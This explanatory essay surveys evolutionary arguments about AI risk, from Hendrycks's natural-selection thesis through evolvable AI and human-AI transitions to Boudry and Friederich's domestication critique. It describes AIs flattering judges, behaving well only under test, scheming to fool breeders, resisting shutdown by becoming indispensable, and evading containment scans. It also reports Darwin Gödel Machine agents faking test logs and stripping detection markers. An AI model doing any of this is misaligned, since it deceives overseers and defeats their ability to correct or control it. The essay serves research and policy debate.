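An AI that knows more than the people who judge it can score higher by appearing useful than by being useful. Suppose the judges are wrong about 5% of the questions they ask. An AI that always gives the true answer will score 95%, while one that always gives the answer the judges expect will score 100%. Training that rewards high scores will then favour flattery over honesty, although nobody wants it to.

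Testing has a similar weakness. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them. Hendrycks adopts the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation that aggressive people mostly restrain themselves when they would face punishment, and so pass on their inclinations. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that lowered emissions during official tests. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well until it was over. Developers who discarded every model that failed would then keep the models best at recognising tests, along with the safe ones.

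According to the argument about self-preservation, a company is more likely to shut down an AI that is easy to deactivate than one tightly integrated into its daily work. An AI could become hard to remove without fearing being switched off. It could run part of a power grid, persuade its owners that an off-switch makes it less reliable, or make people fond of it.

But a system can survive without spreading. A company may keep an old payroll system for decades because replacing it would be difficult, and never buy another like it. Hendrycks tends to count both survival and spread as success. His slides measure propagation by the volume of space and time that information occupies, which would make the payroll system a success even though it has low fitness if fitness is the rate at which a variant propagates. Being hard to switch off would raise an AI's fitness only if it gave the AI more time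 to be copied, or if buyers did not discover the problem until too late.

Hendrycks's most speculative prediction is *fitness convergence*. If AIs could rewrite their own values, some might come to value their own propagation above everything else. They would outcompete AIs that used resources for anything else, and every other value would eventually disappear. This would require competition so intense that diverting even a small amount of resources from propagation would eliminate an AI, and few markets are that competitive.

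### Why altruism might not extend to people

Animals often help each other, so natural selection does not always make individuals ruthless. Vampire bats, for instance, share blood with group members that failed to feed that night. Biologists have described several ways such behaviour evolves, and Hendrycks argues that none of them would make AIs kind to people.

Direct reciprocity, or helping someone who is likely to return the favour, works between parties that meet repeatedly and have something to offer each other. Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer AIs that are far more capable than they are, and points out that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Economists might object, correctly, that a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one if each concentrates on what it does relatively well, but this doesn't guarantee the weaker party a living.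 Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but for most farmers the work was no longer worth the cost of the feed.

Indirect reciprocity works through reputation, since others are more willing to help someone known to be helpful. It has the same limitation, because people's good opinion would matter little to AIs that no longer needed their help. The textbook adds that an AI might do better with a reputation for ruthlessness, because others might give way out of fear.

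Kin selection favours helping relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed this as a rule: helping spreads when

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper and r is their relatedness. For full siblings, r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For two copies of the same AI, r would be about 1, and one copy would sacrifice itself whenever the other gained more than it lost. Between an AI and a person, r is about zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough. The 2023 paper states the inequality the wrong way round, but its conclusion follows from the correct version. Kin selection would make AIs favour each other, much as people favour each other over cows.

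Group selection occurs when groups whose members help each other outcompete groups whose members do not. A group of people and AIs would do better than a group of AIs alone only if the people contributed something. Competition between groups also encourages hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards other troops, and AIs might treat people as outsiders too.

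Finally, a more intelligent AI might work out that it ought to treat people well. Hendrycks objects that this would protect us only if three conditions hold: moral truths exist and reason can discover them, those truths are good for people, and AIs act on them. Someone who is 70% confident of each condition, and treats them as independent, should be only 34% confident of all three. Even familiar moral theories could be bad for people. An AI that wanted to maximise total happiness might replace people with digital minds that were happier and used less energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to lie to us or kill us but take no interest in whether our lives went well.

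The biological arguments all describe a time when AIs are much more capable than people and deal mainly with each other. Before then, people decide which AIs to keep, so treating people well is a good way for an AI to spread. Habits from that period might also last. Many people care about whales and stray dogs, which will never return their kindness, even though human kindness probably evolved among people who could return it. Hendrycks could answer that AIs without the habit of treating people well would spread faster once it stopped being useful. How much faster would depend on how much the habit disadvantaged the AIs that had it, which he does not estimate in his paper.

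### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs to get inside a grazing animal. It infects an ant and makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke has no ill will toward the ant, but it spreads its own genetic information at the ant's expense. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly in the same sense, even if it doesn't know what a human is. He says the same of an AI that helps people build better AIs that are harder to understand.

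The 2023 paper describes selfish behaviour as increasing an agent's own propagation, "often at the expense of others". The word "often" allows for selfish behaviour that harms nobody. If such behaviour counts, the second premise is close to a truism, since anything that natural selection has made common must have been good at spreading. The 2025 textbook drops the "often", so selfish behaviour there always comes at others' expense.

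Even the stricter definition is broad. Power looms spread at the expense of hand weavers, and electronic calculators at the expense of people who did sums for a living. Both would count as selfish, though neither was likely to take control of anything. The definition also ignores benefits. Cheaper cloth helped nearly everyone who bought clothes, and an AI that replaced a hundred clerks and cured a disease would still count as selfish.

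Hendrycks stretches the word further by applying it to information as well as individuals. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic, but the information in its genes is selfish, because the bee's relatives carry the same information and survive. He likewise calls AIs selfish if they are kind to similar AIs but not to people. *Evolutionary Pressures*, the textbook's online summary of the argument, even claims that altruism towards relatives has no counterpart at the level of information, where selection will tend to produce selfishness. It is hard to see what else selection could produce at that level.

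The introduction to the 2023 paper then describes selfish AIs as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans". This claim about motives does not follow from a definition that leaves motives out. A mother who looks after her child helps spread her own genes, but she does care about the child. If people kept and copied the AIs that cared about them, caring about people would spread an AI's information at the expense of its rivals, and the definition would count that AI as selfish.

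Hendrycks could reply that an AI that only pretended to care would spread just as well, and could stop pretending when that served its aims. That may be true of a very capable AI. A less capable one would have to understand its situation, hide its aims and wait, and people might well discard AIs that did this badly before any became good at it.

The definition therefore makes the second premise easier to accept but doesn't make its consequences more alarming. The danger comes from deception, rule-breaking and resistance to being switched off, and these will spread only if people fail to notice them or won't give anything up to avoid them. Boudry and Friederich doubt that people who plan ahead would select such traits, even in a ruthless market, because they could choose docile and obedient AIs instead. They do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision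 would be a grave danger. Hendrycks sees little use in separating natural from artificial selection, because competition largely dictates what people choose. Critics object that this lets him shift between two senses of "natural selection".

### Remedies

Hendrycks does not think this outcome is inevitable, and he proposes combining several imperfect safeguards. Developers could train AIs to weigh several moral theories against each other, add an artificial conscience that blocks unacceptable actions, and inspect models for hidden plans. A coalition of AIs, which he calls an "AI Leviathan", might restrain the selfish ones. He also wants more safety research, and argues that governments should not give AIs rights for several decades, because AI rights would take away much of people's influence over which AIs spread.

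Regulation could help too. If a government barred the sale of unsafe AIs, companies would gain much less by building them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want such rules in place before a disaster, whereas most aviation rules followed crashes.

His most ambitious proposal is that companies and countries cooperate to remove the competitive pressure. The 2025 textbook explains the reasoning with an imaginary population of foxes that share all their food. In a famine, a fox that steals from the common store will raise more cubs than the others, and if the cubs inherit the habit, thieves will take over the population. When food is plentiful, stealing brings little advantage, and the other foxes may punish it. Hendrycks infers that AIs would become less selfish if their makers were under less pressure to compete. But no company or country can relieve that pressure alone, because if it slows down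 and its rivals do not, their AIs will spread instead of its own.

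## The view that AI could begin to evolve on its own

In Hendrycks's argument, people decide which AI systems spread, although competition narrows their choices. If AI systems reproduced without people, easing that competition would no longer be enough. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think such systems may soon emerge. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. A system's successors might inherit changes to its code, the way it learns, or the instructions that determine where it runs.

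### Breeders and ecosystems

In what the paper calls a breeder scenario, people set the criteria of selection and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. The same software could move from one scenario to the other. Suppose a company runs AI agents that do odd jobs online. Its engineers act as breeders when they copy whichever version completes the most jobs. But if the agents could rent servers with their earnings and start new copies there, the versions that earned the most would become common whether or not the engineers liked them.

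Since the 1960s, programmers have bred software by generating variants of a program, testing them and varying the best ones again. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes some of the paper's recent examples. In one, the AutoML-Zero system evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. Researchers have also evolved prompts that get past a model's safeguards, so a breeder scenario can produce harmful traits if someone wants them.

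The evidence about ecosystem scenarios comes mostly from small digital worlds such as Tierra, where self-copying programs evolved parasites that nobody had designed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that selfish behaviour is the default whenever multiplication, heredity, variation and selection combine in an ecosystem. Their conclusion is plausible for Tierra, whose programs competed only for memory and processing time. The odd-job agents would also need customers, and would gain by cheating them only if the customers couldn't detect it or had no alternative.

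### Why AI might evolve faster than life

Unlike a blacksmith's children, who do not inherit the strong arms that come from years of hammering, an AI's successors can inherit what it has learned, because developers, or the AI itself, can save the changes in the file from which the successors start. They can also store what a model has learned in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model, or merge the weights of several models into one. A single successor could therefore inherit improvements from many unrelated systems.

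Variation in AI systems can also be directed. A language model can work out what a program lacks, write the missing part and test it. Genetic mutations, by contrast, arise regardless of whether they would help, and most of those that have any effect are harmful.

Finally, AI can copy working code whole. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated species, so they don't have to wait for the right mutations. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks explains how a language model could do the same by predicting what it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code that does it. If a defence requires three separate changes that are useless except together, and each occurs by chance in one copy in a million, all three will occur together in one copy in a million million million. A program that finds the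 finished defence in a public code library needs to copy it only once. This comparison overstates AI's advantage, because most complex traits in nature evolved through intermediate stages that were useful in themselves, but copying skips those stages too.

Faster evolution does not by itself make selfish traits more likely. In the Price equation, learning and design act through the transmission term, which can work against selection, as it did when developers corrected engagement-seeking assistants. The same term would reinforce selection if AI systems did the designing and aimed to spread themselves. Faster evolution is therefore most dangerous once people no longer control the purpose of the changes.

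### Evolvability as a threshold

Many discussions of AI risk treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, as the point at which extreme danger begins. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard AGI as an arbitrary threshold. They think a more important one may be the level of complexity at which AI can evolve towards still greater complexity. An AI beyond that point could reach human-level intelligence without anyone building it to, and could do great harm before then.

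Their main reason is that organisms don't need to be clever to harm others. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate mammals far more complex than itself. Its other examples include cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, simply by photosynthesising, and so made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life.

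An AI could likewise harm people just by using resources they need. Suppose a self-copying program occupies a millionth of the world's computing power and doubles every month. If nothing slowed it down, it would need all of it after twenty months. An earlier paper, *Robot Evolution*, argued similarly that robots with only the intelligence of an animal could do serious damage, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

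These examples show that a simple replicator can be dangerous once established, but not that a simple AI could establish itself. The ancestors of the rabies virus had long been evolving inside animals, whereas a self-copying AI would start among computers whose owners delete programs they don't recognise. Computer worms spread without any intelligence, but they are small and can run on almost any machine, while a large language model needs expensive chips that somebody is paying for. An AI that could find such chips, break in and stay hidden might already be close to human level in computer security, in which case the two thresholds would not be far apart. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, and take them as a sign that the danger is near.

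### How imperfect control selects for escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that attempts to control evolving AI would have the same effect as antibiotics, which kill most of the bacteria in a patient but leave any that happen to be resistant to survive and multiply. They write that a containment measure that isn't completely effective is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because the ability to evade it becomes the most valuable trait a system can have.

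Suppose a million copies of a program are running on the internet, and security companies run a scan that removes 99.9% of them. One copy in 10,000 has a difference in its code that cuts its chance of removal to 50%. After each scan, the survivors copy themselves until there are a million again, and copies of a program with the difference inherit it.

| Scan | Share of evasive copies beforehand | Share of all copies removed |
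|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Second | 4.8% | 97.5% |
| Third | 96.2% | 52% |
| Fourth | 99.99% | 50% |

The first scan appears very successful, but by the third, scanning has nearly stopped working. An evasive copy is 500 times as likely as an ordinary one to survive a scan, so each scan multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by 500. If the scan removed only 90% of ordinary copies, the ratio would grow only fivefold per scan. A scan that removes more ordinary copies therefore selects more strongly for evasion, unless it is good enough to leave no survivors.

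But the example assumes that evasive copies already exist, and that the defenders never change their scan. Doctors often treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs at once, since a microbe that resists one drug will probably succumb to another. If one copy in 10,000 could evade one scan, one in 10,000 could evade a second, and the two abilities arose independently, only one in 100 million could evade both, so a population of a million would probably contain none. Defenders can also change their scans as attackers adapt. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that AI reproducing in the wild would be very hard to eradicate, and notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. That record is only moderately reassuring,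 because people had to write most of the improvements to computer viruses, while an evolving AI could produce its own.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

People disagree about how close this danger is, and the disagreement centres on an experiment in which AI agents rewrote their own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had imagined a "Gödel machine" that would change its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with trial and error in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

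Their system varies the code of a coding agent, which is the program that surrounds a language model and gives it tools and a way of working. The language model itself stays the same. A run starts with one agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files, and then repeats the following steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring so far, but every agent keeps some chance.
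2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The program tests the new agent on coding problems. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that, after 80 rounds, its system's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The system did worse when the original agent designed all the successors, and when each agent had to build on the latest version instead of on any agent in the archive. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, so keeping only the top scorer would have eliminated that lineage.

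The experiment supports the claim about speed. Its agents improved quickly because so many of the changes were useful, whereas eighty random edits to a computer program would probably all have broken it. The speed did not come from short generations. The Decoder reports that one run took two weeks, which works out at about six new agents a day, while a gut bacterium in ideal conditions can divide about seventy times a day.

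Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that techniques like this one are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. They point out that the search improves the system's ability to program as well as its test scores. A system that programs better writes better successors, so the capacity to evolve can also evolve.

Boudry considers the experiment ordinary breeding, because people chose both benchmarks and an agent's score largely determined whether it had descendants. No agent reproduced outside the experiment or escaped the criteria that people had set.

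Boudry is right that humans did the selecting. Zhang's team also wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not alter it. But an AI supplied the variation by thinking of each new feature and writing it. That is a real change from older kinds of breeding, in which the plants and animals did not design their own new traits, but it is still a breeder scenario. It would become an ecosystem scenario only if the agents also influenced which of them reproduced, for example by obtaining their own computing power.

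Some agents did influence their scores in unintended ways. Sakana AI reports that agents sometimes faked logs to show that their code had passed tests they had never run. When the researchers rewarded agents for avoiding this, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false logs, against its instructions. The researchers caught it because they had a record of every change. This is a failure of breeding, in which the researchers selected for a score that had stopped measuring what they cared about.

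Another self-improving system, the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judges an agent by the scores of its descendants, much as a cattle breeder judges a bull by how much milk his daughters give. Hyperagents and the older Gödel Agent can rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains. People still supply the tests in most of this work, and the Cambridge ML Systems Lab's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that an agent can only become as good as the test that scores it. Researchers therefore have a reason to loosen their own control over selection. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) announced a method for getting past that limit. If tests came to change along with the agents, people would have less and less say over what counts as success, even while they could still switch everything off.

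### Major evolutionary transitions

Szathmáry is best known for a theory he developed with the biologist John Maynard Smith in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new whole, or the way information is inherited changes. For example, separate genes joined into chromosomes, and cells that once lived on their own became parts of animals and plants. Human language is a transition of the second kind because it lets people inherit knowledge that is not in their genes.

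Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could be another such transition, a possible "Life 2.0". As early signs, they point to new forms of inheritance, such as adapters and recipes for merging models, and to teams of agents that work as a unit. According to The Brighter Side of News, they also say that AI lacks self-maintenance, since people provide the hardware and electricity, and open-ended evolution, which restrictions on how people deploy it still prevent.

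In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the work, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". The theory of major transitions does not imply this. Bacteria are still everywhere, billions of years after more complex cells appeared, and single-celled organisms survived the rise of animals. The case for replacement depends on the separate claim that AI and people would compete for the same resources, as oxygen-producing microbes and their predecessors competed for the same planet.

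### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that people could combine with their AI devices rather than be replaced by AI. He compares this to the origin of the complex cell, in which one microbe began living inside another and the two lost the ability to reproduce separately.

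For this to happen, the pair would have to meet Lewontin's conditions as a unit. Pairs would have to differ, some would have to leave more descendants than others, and a child and its AI would have to resemble the child's parents and their AIs. AI devices don't have offspring, but Rainey thinks a simple rule could make up for this. A government might require everyone to have an AI device, and require parents to have the contents of theirs copied to their children's devices.

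An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can turn a mixture into a unit of selection. Rainey's laboratory filled sixty small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in their fluorescent colour. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the thirty wells with the most even mixture and used each to start two new ones. Green bacteria grow slightly faster than red ones, and when the researchers chose wells at random, green had taken over all of them after 35 rounds. When they chose the most even wells, both colours survived. The rule made each colour's survival depend on the other's, although the bacteria had not evolved to cooperate. Rainey expects that under such a rule, partners would eventually evolve ways of staying together, making the rule unnecessary.

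In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg imagine a single AI spread across the world, which does not reproduce but learns from people and coordinates what they do. People would reproduce and supply the energy, and the AI would handle the information. Rainey explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that this would not be enough to form a new evolutionary individual. A permanent AI could change which people have the most children, but the combination of people and AI would have no offspring of its own. For it to have offspring, either AI lineages would have to reproduce by themselves and become tied to people, or AI would have to pass from parents to children as part of the children's upbringing.

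Inheritance within families seems unlikely to stay faithful for long enough. Human generations last about 25 years, and companies update their AI products many times in that time. If each year's updates replaced only a tenth of what an assistant had learned from a family, about 7% would be left after one generation. Most families would also get the same updates from the same few companies, so a child's AI would resemble a stranger's almost as much as it resembled the parents'.

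Rainey's example of businesses is more convincing. Firms vary and compete, but they rarely have offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, training and decisions were all in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to another city and hire new people to work with it. The new firm could be set up within months and would closely resemble the old one. Rainey expects such firms to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

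Humans would survive in this outcome, but perhaps in a subordinate position. One of the microbes that formed the complex cell became the nucleus, which contains most of the genes. The other lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, to which Blackmore also compared people. Rainey adds that evolutionary theory does not guarantee the commanding role to the partner that started the process. Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many earlier transitions the parts lost autonomy but formed something more complex and stable, though this may be less reassuring to the people who would lose theirs.

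### Proposed rules on reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want governments to act on each of the conditions for evolution. To limit reproduction, they propose that an AI should need human approval before deploying itself or running on its own servers. To control inheritance, regulators would treat model variants as genetic material, with records of where each adapter and merged model came from and a review before use. To change what selection favours, developers would routinely test for deception, so that deceptive systems spread less. The proposals also include licences, staged releases, independent audits and ways for people to override a system.

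Above all, they want humans to have complete central control over AI reproduction. Their argument about antibiotics explains why they insist on this, but it also suggests that no government will achieve it. Anyone who has downloaded a model from a public platform such as Hugging Face can copy it. Incomplete rules could still help if they came early enough. Control selects for evasion only among systems that already reproduce and pass on their differences. Before such systems exist, a rule that halved the number of laboratories experimenting with self-deploying agents would roughly halve the chances of an accident, because nothing could yet adapt to the rule.

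Regulators would have to recognise that point when it came. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to enforce until someone can measure it. They would have assessors check five things:

- whether a system can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later copies
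- whether it can change them
- what rewards or pressures favour some versions over others
- what access it has to browsers, cloud servers, robots and the like

Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to record the descent of every part that can be inherited, and not to release agents that could acquire cloud servers or deploy themselves unsupervised. They also want every variant of an agent to carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. That would work for agents on a company's own servers, but revoking a signature does not delete a copy that someone has already downloaded.

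## The view that AI is bred by people, like domestic animals

A developer who can revoke an AI agent's digital signature controls its reproduction much as a farmer controls a bull's. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that people already have this kind of control over AI, and that it undermines Hendrycks's prediction. In their *Philosophical Studies* paper *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows.

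Friederich worries about AI much more than Boudry does, so writing the paper was partly a contest between them. According to Boudry, each moved toward the other's view. Friederich now worries less that evolution will produce selfish AI, though he still fears other disasters, and Boudry takes evolutionary dangers more seriously than he did.

### Darwinian spaces

Processes that meet Lewontin's conditions differ a great deal. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith described evolving populations by their position in a *Darwinian space*, whose dimensions measure how closely a population resembles a textbook case of natural selection. One dimension is how accurately traits pass from parent to offspring. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. A third is whether small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness.

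Many real processes are marginal cases of natural selection. Empires grow while their neighbours shrink, but they don't have offspring. Cells in a growing body divide at different rates, but not because some are fitter than others. Boudry and Friederich consider AI development marginal too, because of where it falls on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
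| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional errors that supply variation | Almost perfect for files, so variation comes mainly from elsewhere |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from a small revision to a complete redesign |
| Horizontal transmission | Little; offspring inherit from one or two parents | A great deal; companies borrow from rivals and from published models |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | Engineers design variants, and people choose among them |

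Natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Cells copying DNA initially make about one error per 100,000 letters. In complex cells, repair mechanisms reduce this to at most about one in ten billion, or an average of up to 0.3 errors each time a cell copies three billion letters. Computers can check a copied model against the original and correct any difference, so copying errors are an unlikely source of new traits in AI. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not make clear where AI's variation will come from, or whether it will be small errors or large deliberate changes.

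The size of changes matters because complex traits in nature usually take many generations to build up, although a single mutation can occasionally produce an extra limb. An engineer can replace a whole design at once, and a trait that had built up slowly in the old design might disappear with it. The trait might survive if the engineer trained the new model on text the old one generated.

Horizontal transmission mixes lineages, and Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" as a result. This makes AI less like the textbook case of natural selection, but not obviously safer. Blackmore thought that horizontal transmission could make digital information more dangerous, and bacteria also spread antibiotic resistance horizontally.

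Their argument therefore rests mainly on the last dimension. People can direct evolution by designing the variants, by choosing which ones reproduce, or both, and Boudry and Friederich consider the choosing more important. Plant breeders, for example, sometimes bombard seeds with radiation to cause random mutations, but they still decide which plants to keep.

### Two senses of natural selection

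Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers selection by breeders, to argue that AI will undergo natural selection. But his examples of selection producing selfishness come from blind selection, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Male lions, for instance, kill cubs fathered by their rivals, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young.

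Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as lions do, because they vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But owners have usually killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, and most dogs are friendly as a result. Suppose that half the dogs in a wild pack bite others to get food, and that these biters raise three puppies for every two that the rest raise. If puppies behave exactly as their parents do, 60% of the next generation will bite. If the same dogs lived in a village where people killed many of the biters, so that biters raised only one puppy for every two that the rest raised, the share would fall to 33%.

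Hendrycks could reply that he ignores the distinction openly. He writes in an appendix to his paper that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree as far as Lewontin's conditions are concerned, and they consider it a purely verbal question whether breeding counts as natural selection. But they object that predicting traits, rather than just establishing that selection is happening, requires knowing who or what is selecting.

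This is a good objection to using lions as evidence about AI, but it does not answer Hendrycks's separate argument about companies, in which an agent told not to get caught breaking the law earns more than one told never to break it. In that argument, people select the agents, and competition leads them to select badly. Boudry and Friederich respond mainly by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that became safer over time.

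They also object to describing everything that spreads as selfish. People breed more cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears. Saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate people by producing ears they can't resist is not strictly false, but it explains nothing further. Talk of selfish genes or selfish memes is more useful when nobody is choosing deliberately. Boudry can therefore treat beliefs about witches, which people copied without much thought, as parasites and still regard chatbots as domestic animals.

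### Domesticated does not mean safe

Biologists usually define domestication by control of reproduction. If people decide which animals breed, the population is domesticated, and if the animals escape and choose their own mates, they have gone feral. Control can also be partial. Most house cats roam unsupervised and find their own mates, so many biologists consider them only partly domesticated.

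By this standard, AI is thoroughly domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models and leaving altered copies of itself. Companies also select against bad behaviour. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its maker hurries to correct it, and Boudry notes that some models became so cautious that customers found them boring.

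But Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI need not be safe or even docile. An army could fully control which AIs it copied and still breed them to kill as efficiently as possible. Dog breeders have done something similar with the American Bully XL, which can be dangerous to strangers and sometimes to its owner. Breeders also get results they didn't want. Potato breeders, for example, have often produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again.

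So people can control an AI's reproduction without selecting for harmless traits. Hendrycks could accept that AI is domesticated and still predict that armies and unscrupulous companies will breed it to be dangerous. His disagreement with Boudry and Friederich would then be about which traits the breeders want.

### Could a scheming AI fool its breeders?

Unlike a dog, an advanced AI might know what its breeders are looking for. If it already had selfish aims, it could work out that people would reject it for having them, and it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich accept that such an AI would subvert its domestication, but they reply that the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without their developers ever noticing and responding effectively.

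The charge of circularity is weak, because natural selection acts on existing variation and never explains how a trait first appears. A model could become slightly selfish by accident in training. The reply that selection needs many generations is stronger. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate models, of which 900 are docile, 99 are openly selfish and one hides its selfishness perfectly. When the company rejects the 99, the remaining selfish model's share rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, because it does exactly as well as a docile model.

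To spread further, the schemer would need an advantage over the docile models. If people copied it 5% more than each docile model every generation, its descendants would take about 140 generations to match the docile models in number. With a 50% advantage, they would take about 17. Developers would therefore have many chances to find the problem if deception made schemers only slightly more useful, but far fewer if it made them much more useful.

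Boudry and Friederich don't rule out a catastrophe caused by a single deceptive AI. They say only that natural selection would not be the cause, and they admit that this would be little comfort to the victims.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded to the domestication argument in their paper on evolvable AI, published in April 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Boudry answered in an essay and then in a letter to the journal, which printed the three researchers' reply in July. According to The Brighter Side of News, the three think a breeder scenario is less likely than an ecosystem scenario to end in catastrophe. But they doubt that people can keep AI in a breeder scenario.

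The three researchers' doubt is partly about models whose weights anyone can download. Users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify such models cheaply, and the researchers write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and owners produced medieval crops and the older dog breeds through their own decisions, without a central programme and often without intending to change the crop or breed. Boudry adds that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that every AI will end up with the same trait.

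The rejoinder does not address this. Boudry is right that having many breeders is different from having none, but breeders with different tastes can still share one. If nearly all users prefer an assistant that agrees with them, flattery could spread through every lineage. Many separate breeders would also find it harder to undo a mistake. A village could kill a vicious dog, but once thousands of people have downloaded a file, nobody can recall it.

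The three researchers also argue that later users can bring back traits that a company has removed. A company might select for docility, but a social media platform could then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this. He compares it to addictive cigarettes, which did great harm but which people at tobacco companies designed for profit. He rejects the word "selfish" for such traits because they serve the people who chose them.

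The rejoinder doesn't answer this reply either, though the reply supports much of the objection. It settles who is responsible for the harmful traits, but the dispute was about whether such traits would spread, and Boudry agrees that some would. The distinction between programs spread by criminals and feral ones would matter more once the traits had spread, because criminals stop copying a program that no longer makes them money, while a feral program would go on copying itself.

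Another objection is that farmers never bred cattle to be clever. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, explains that breeders selected traits that didn't affect their control over the animals' reproduction. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control other species. This account simplifies the history somewhat, because breeders also selected for docility, which made animals easier to control. But no farmer has had to manage cattle that were approaching human intelligence.

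Boudry uses chess as a counterexample. Programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades, and the machines now play far better than any grandmaster but have not become harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess is a weak test by Boudry's own standards. He and Friederich say a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and they expect AI companies to have strong incentives to build systems that have one. A system that understands its situation could evade control in ways that a chess program can't. The example still shows that a system can be skilled at a task without having any wish to escape.

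In their rejoinder, Müller and colleagues assert that usefulness and controllability conflict. An agent that asks permission before every payment is easier to control than one that doesn't, but less useful to a busy owner. Boudry has not answered this argument. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI wants anything, since people would be giving up control for convenience.

The rejoinder puts more weight on a problem with testing. As AI systems become more complex, developers won't understand the internal causes of their behaviour, so they will have to judge the systems by their outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype. Boudry agrees in his later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, but points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years and produced reliable sheepdogs while knowing nothing about genes.

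That shows that people can breed useful animals without understanding them, but the researchers were concerned about rare and catastrophic failures, which Boudry doesn't address. An AI that fails disastrously once in a million tasks would probably complete a test of 100,000 tasks without a disaster, but if copies of it then performed ten million tasks a day, they would cause about ten disasters daily. A breed of dog with a similarly rare fault would do less damage, because there are fewer dogs and each can bite only the people near it.

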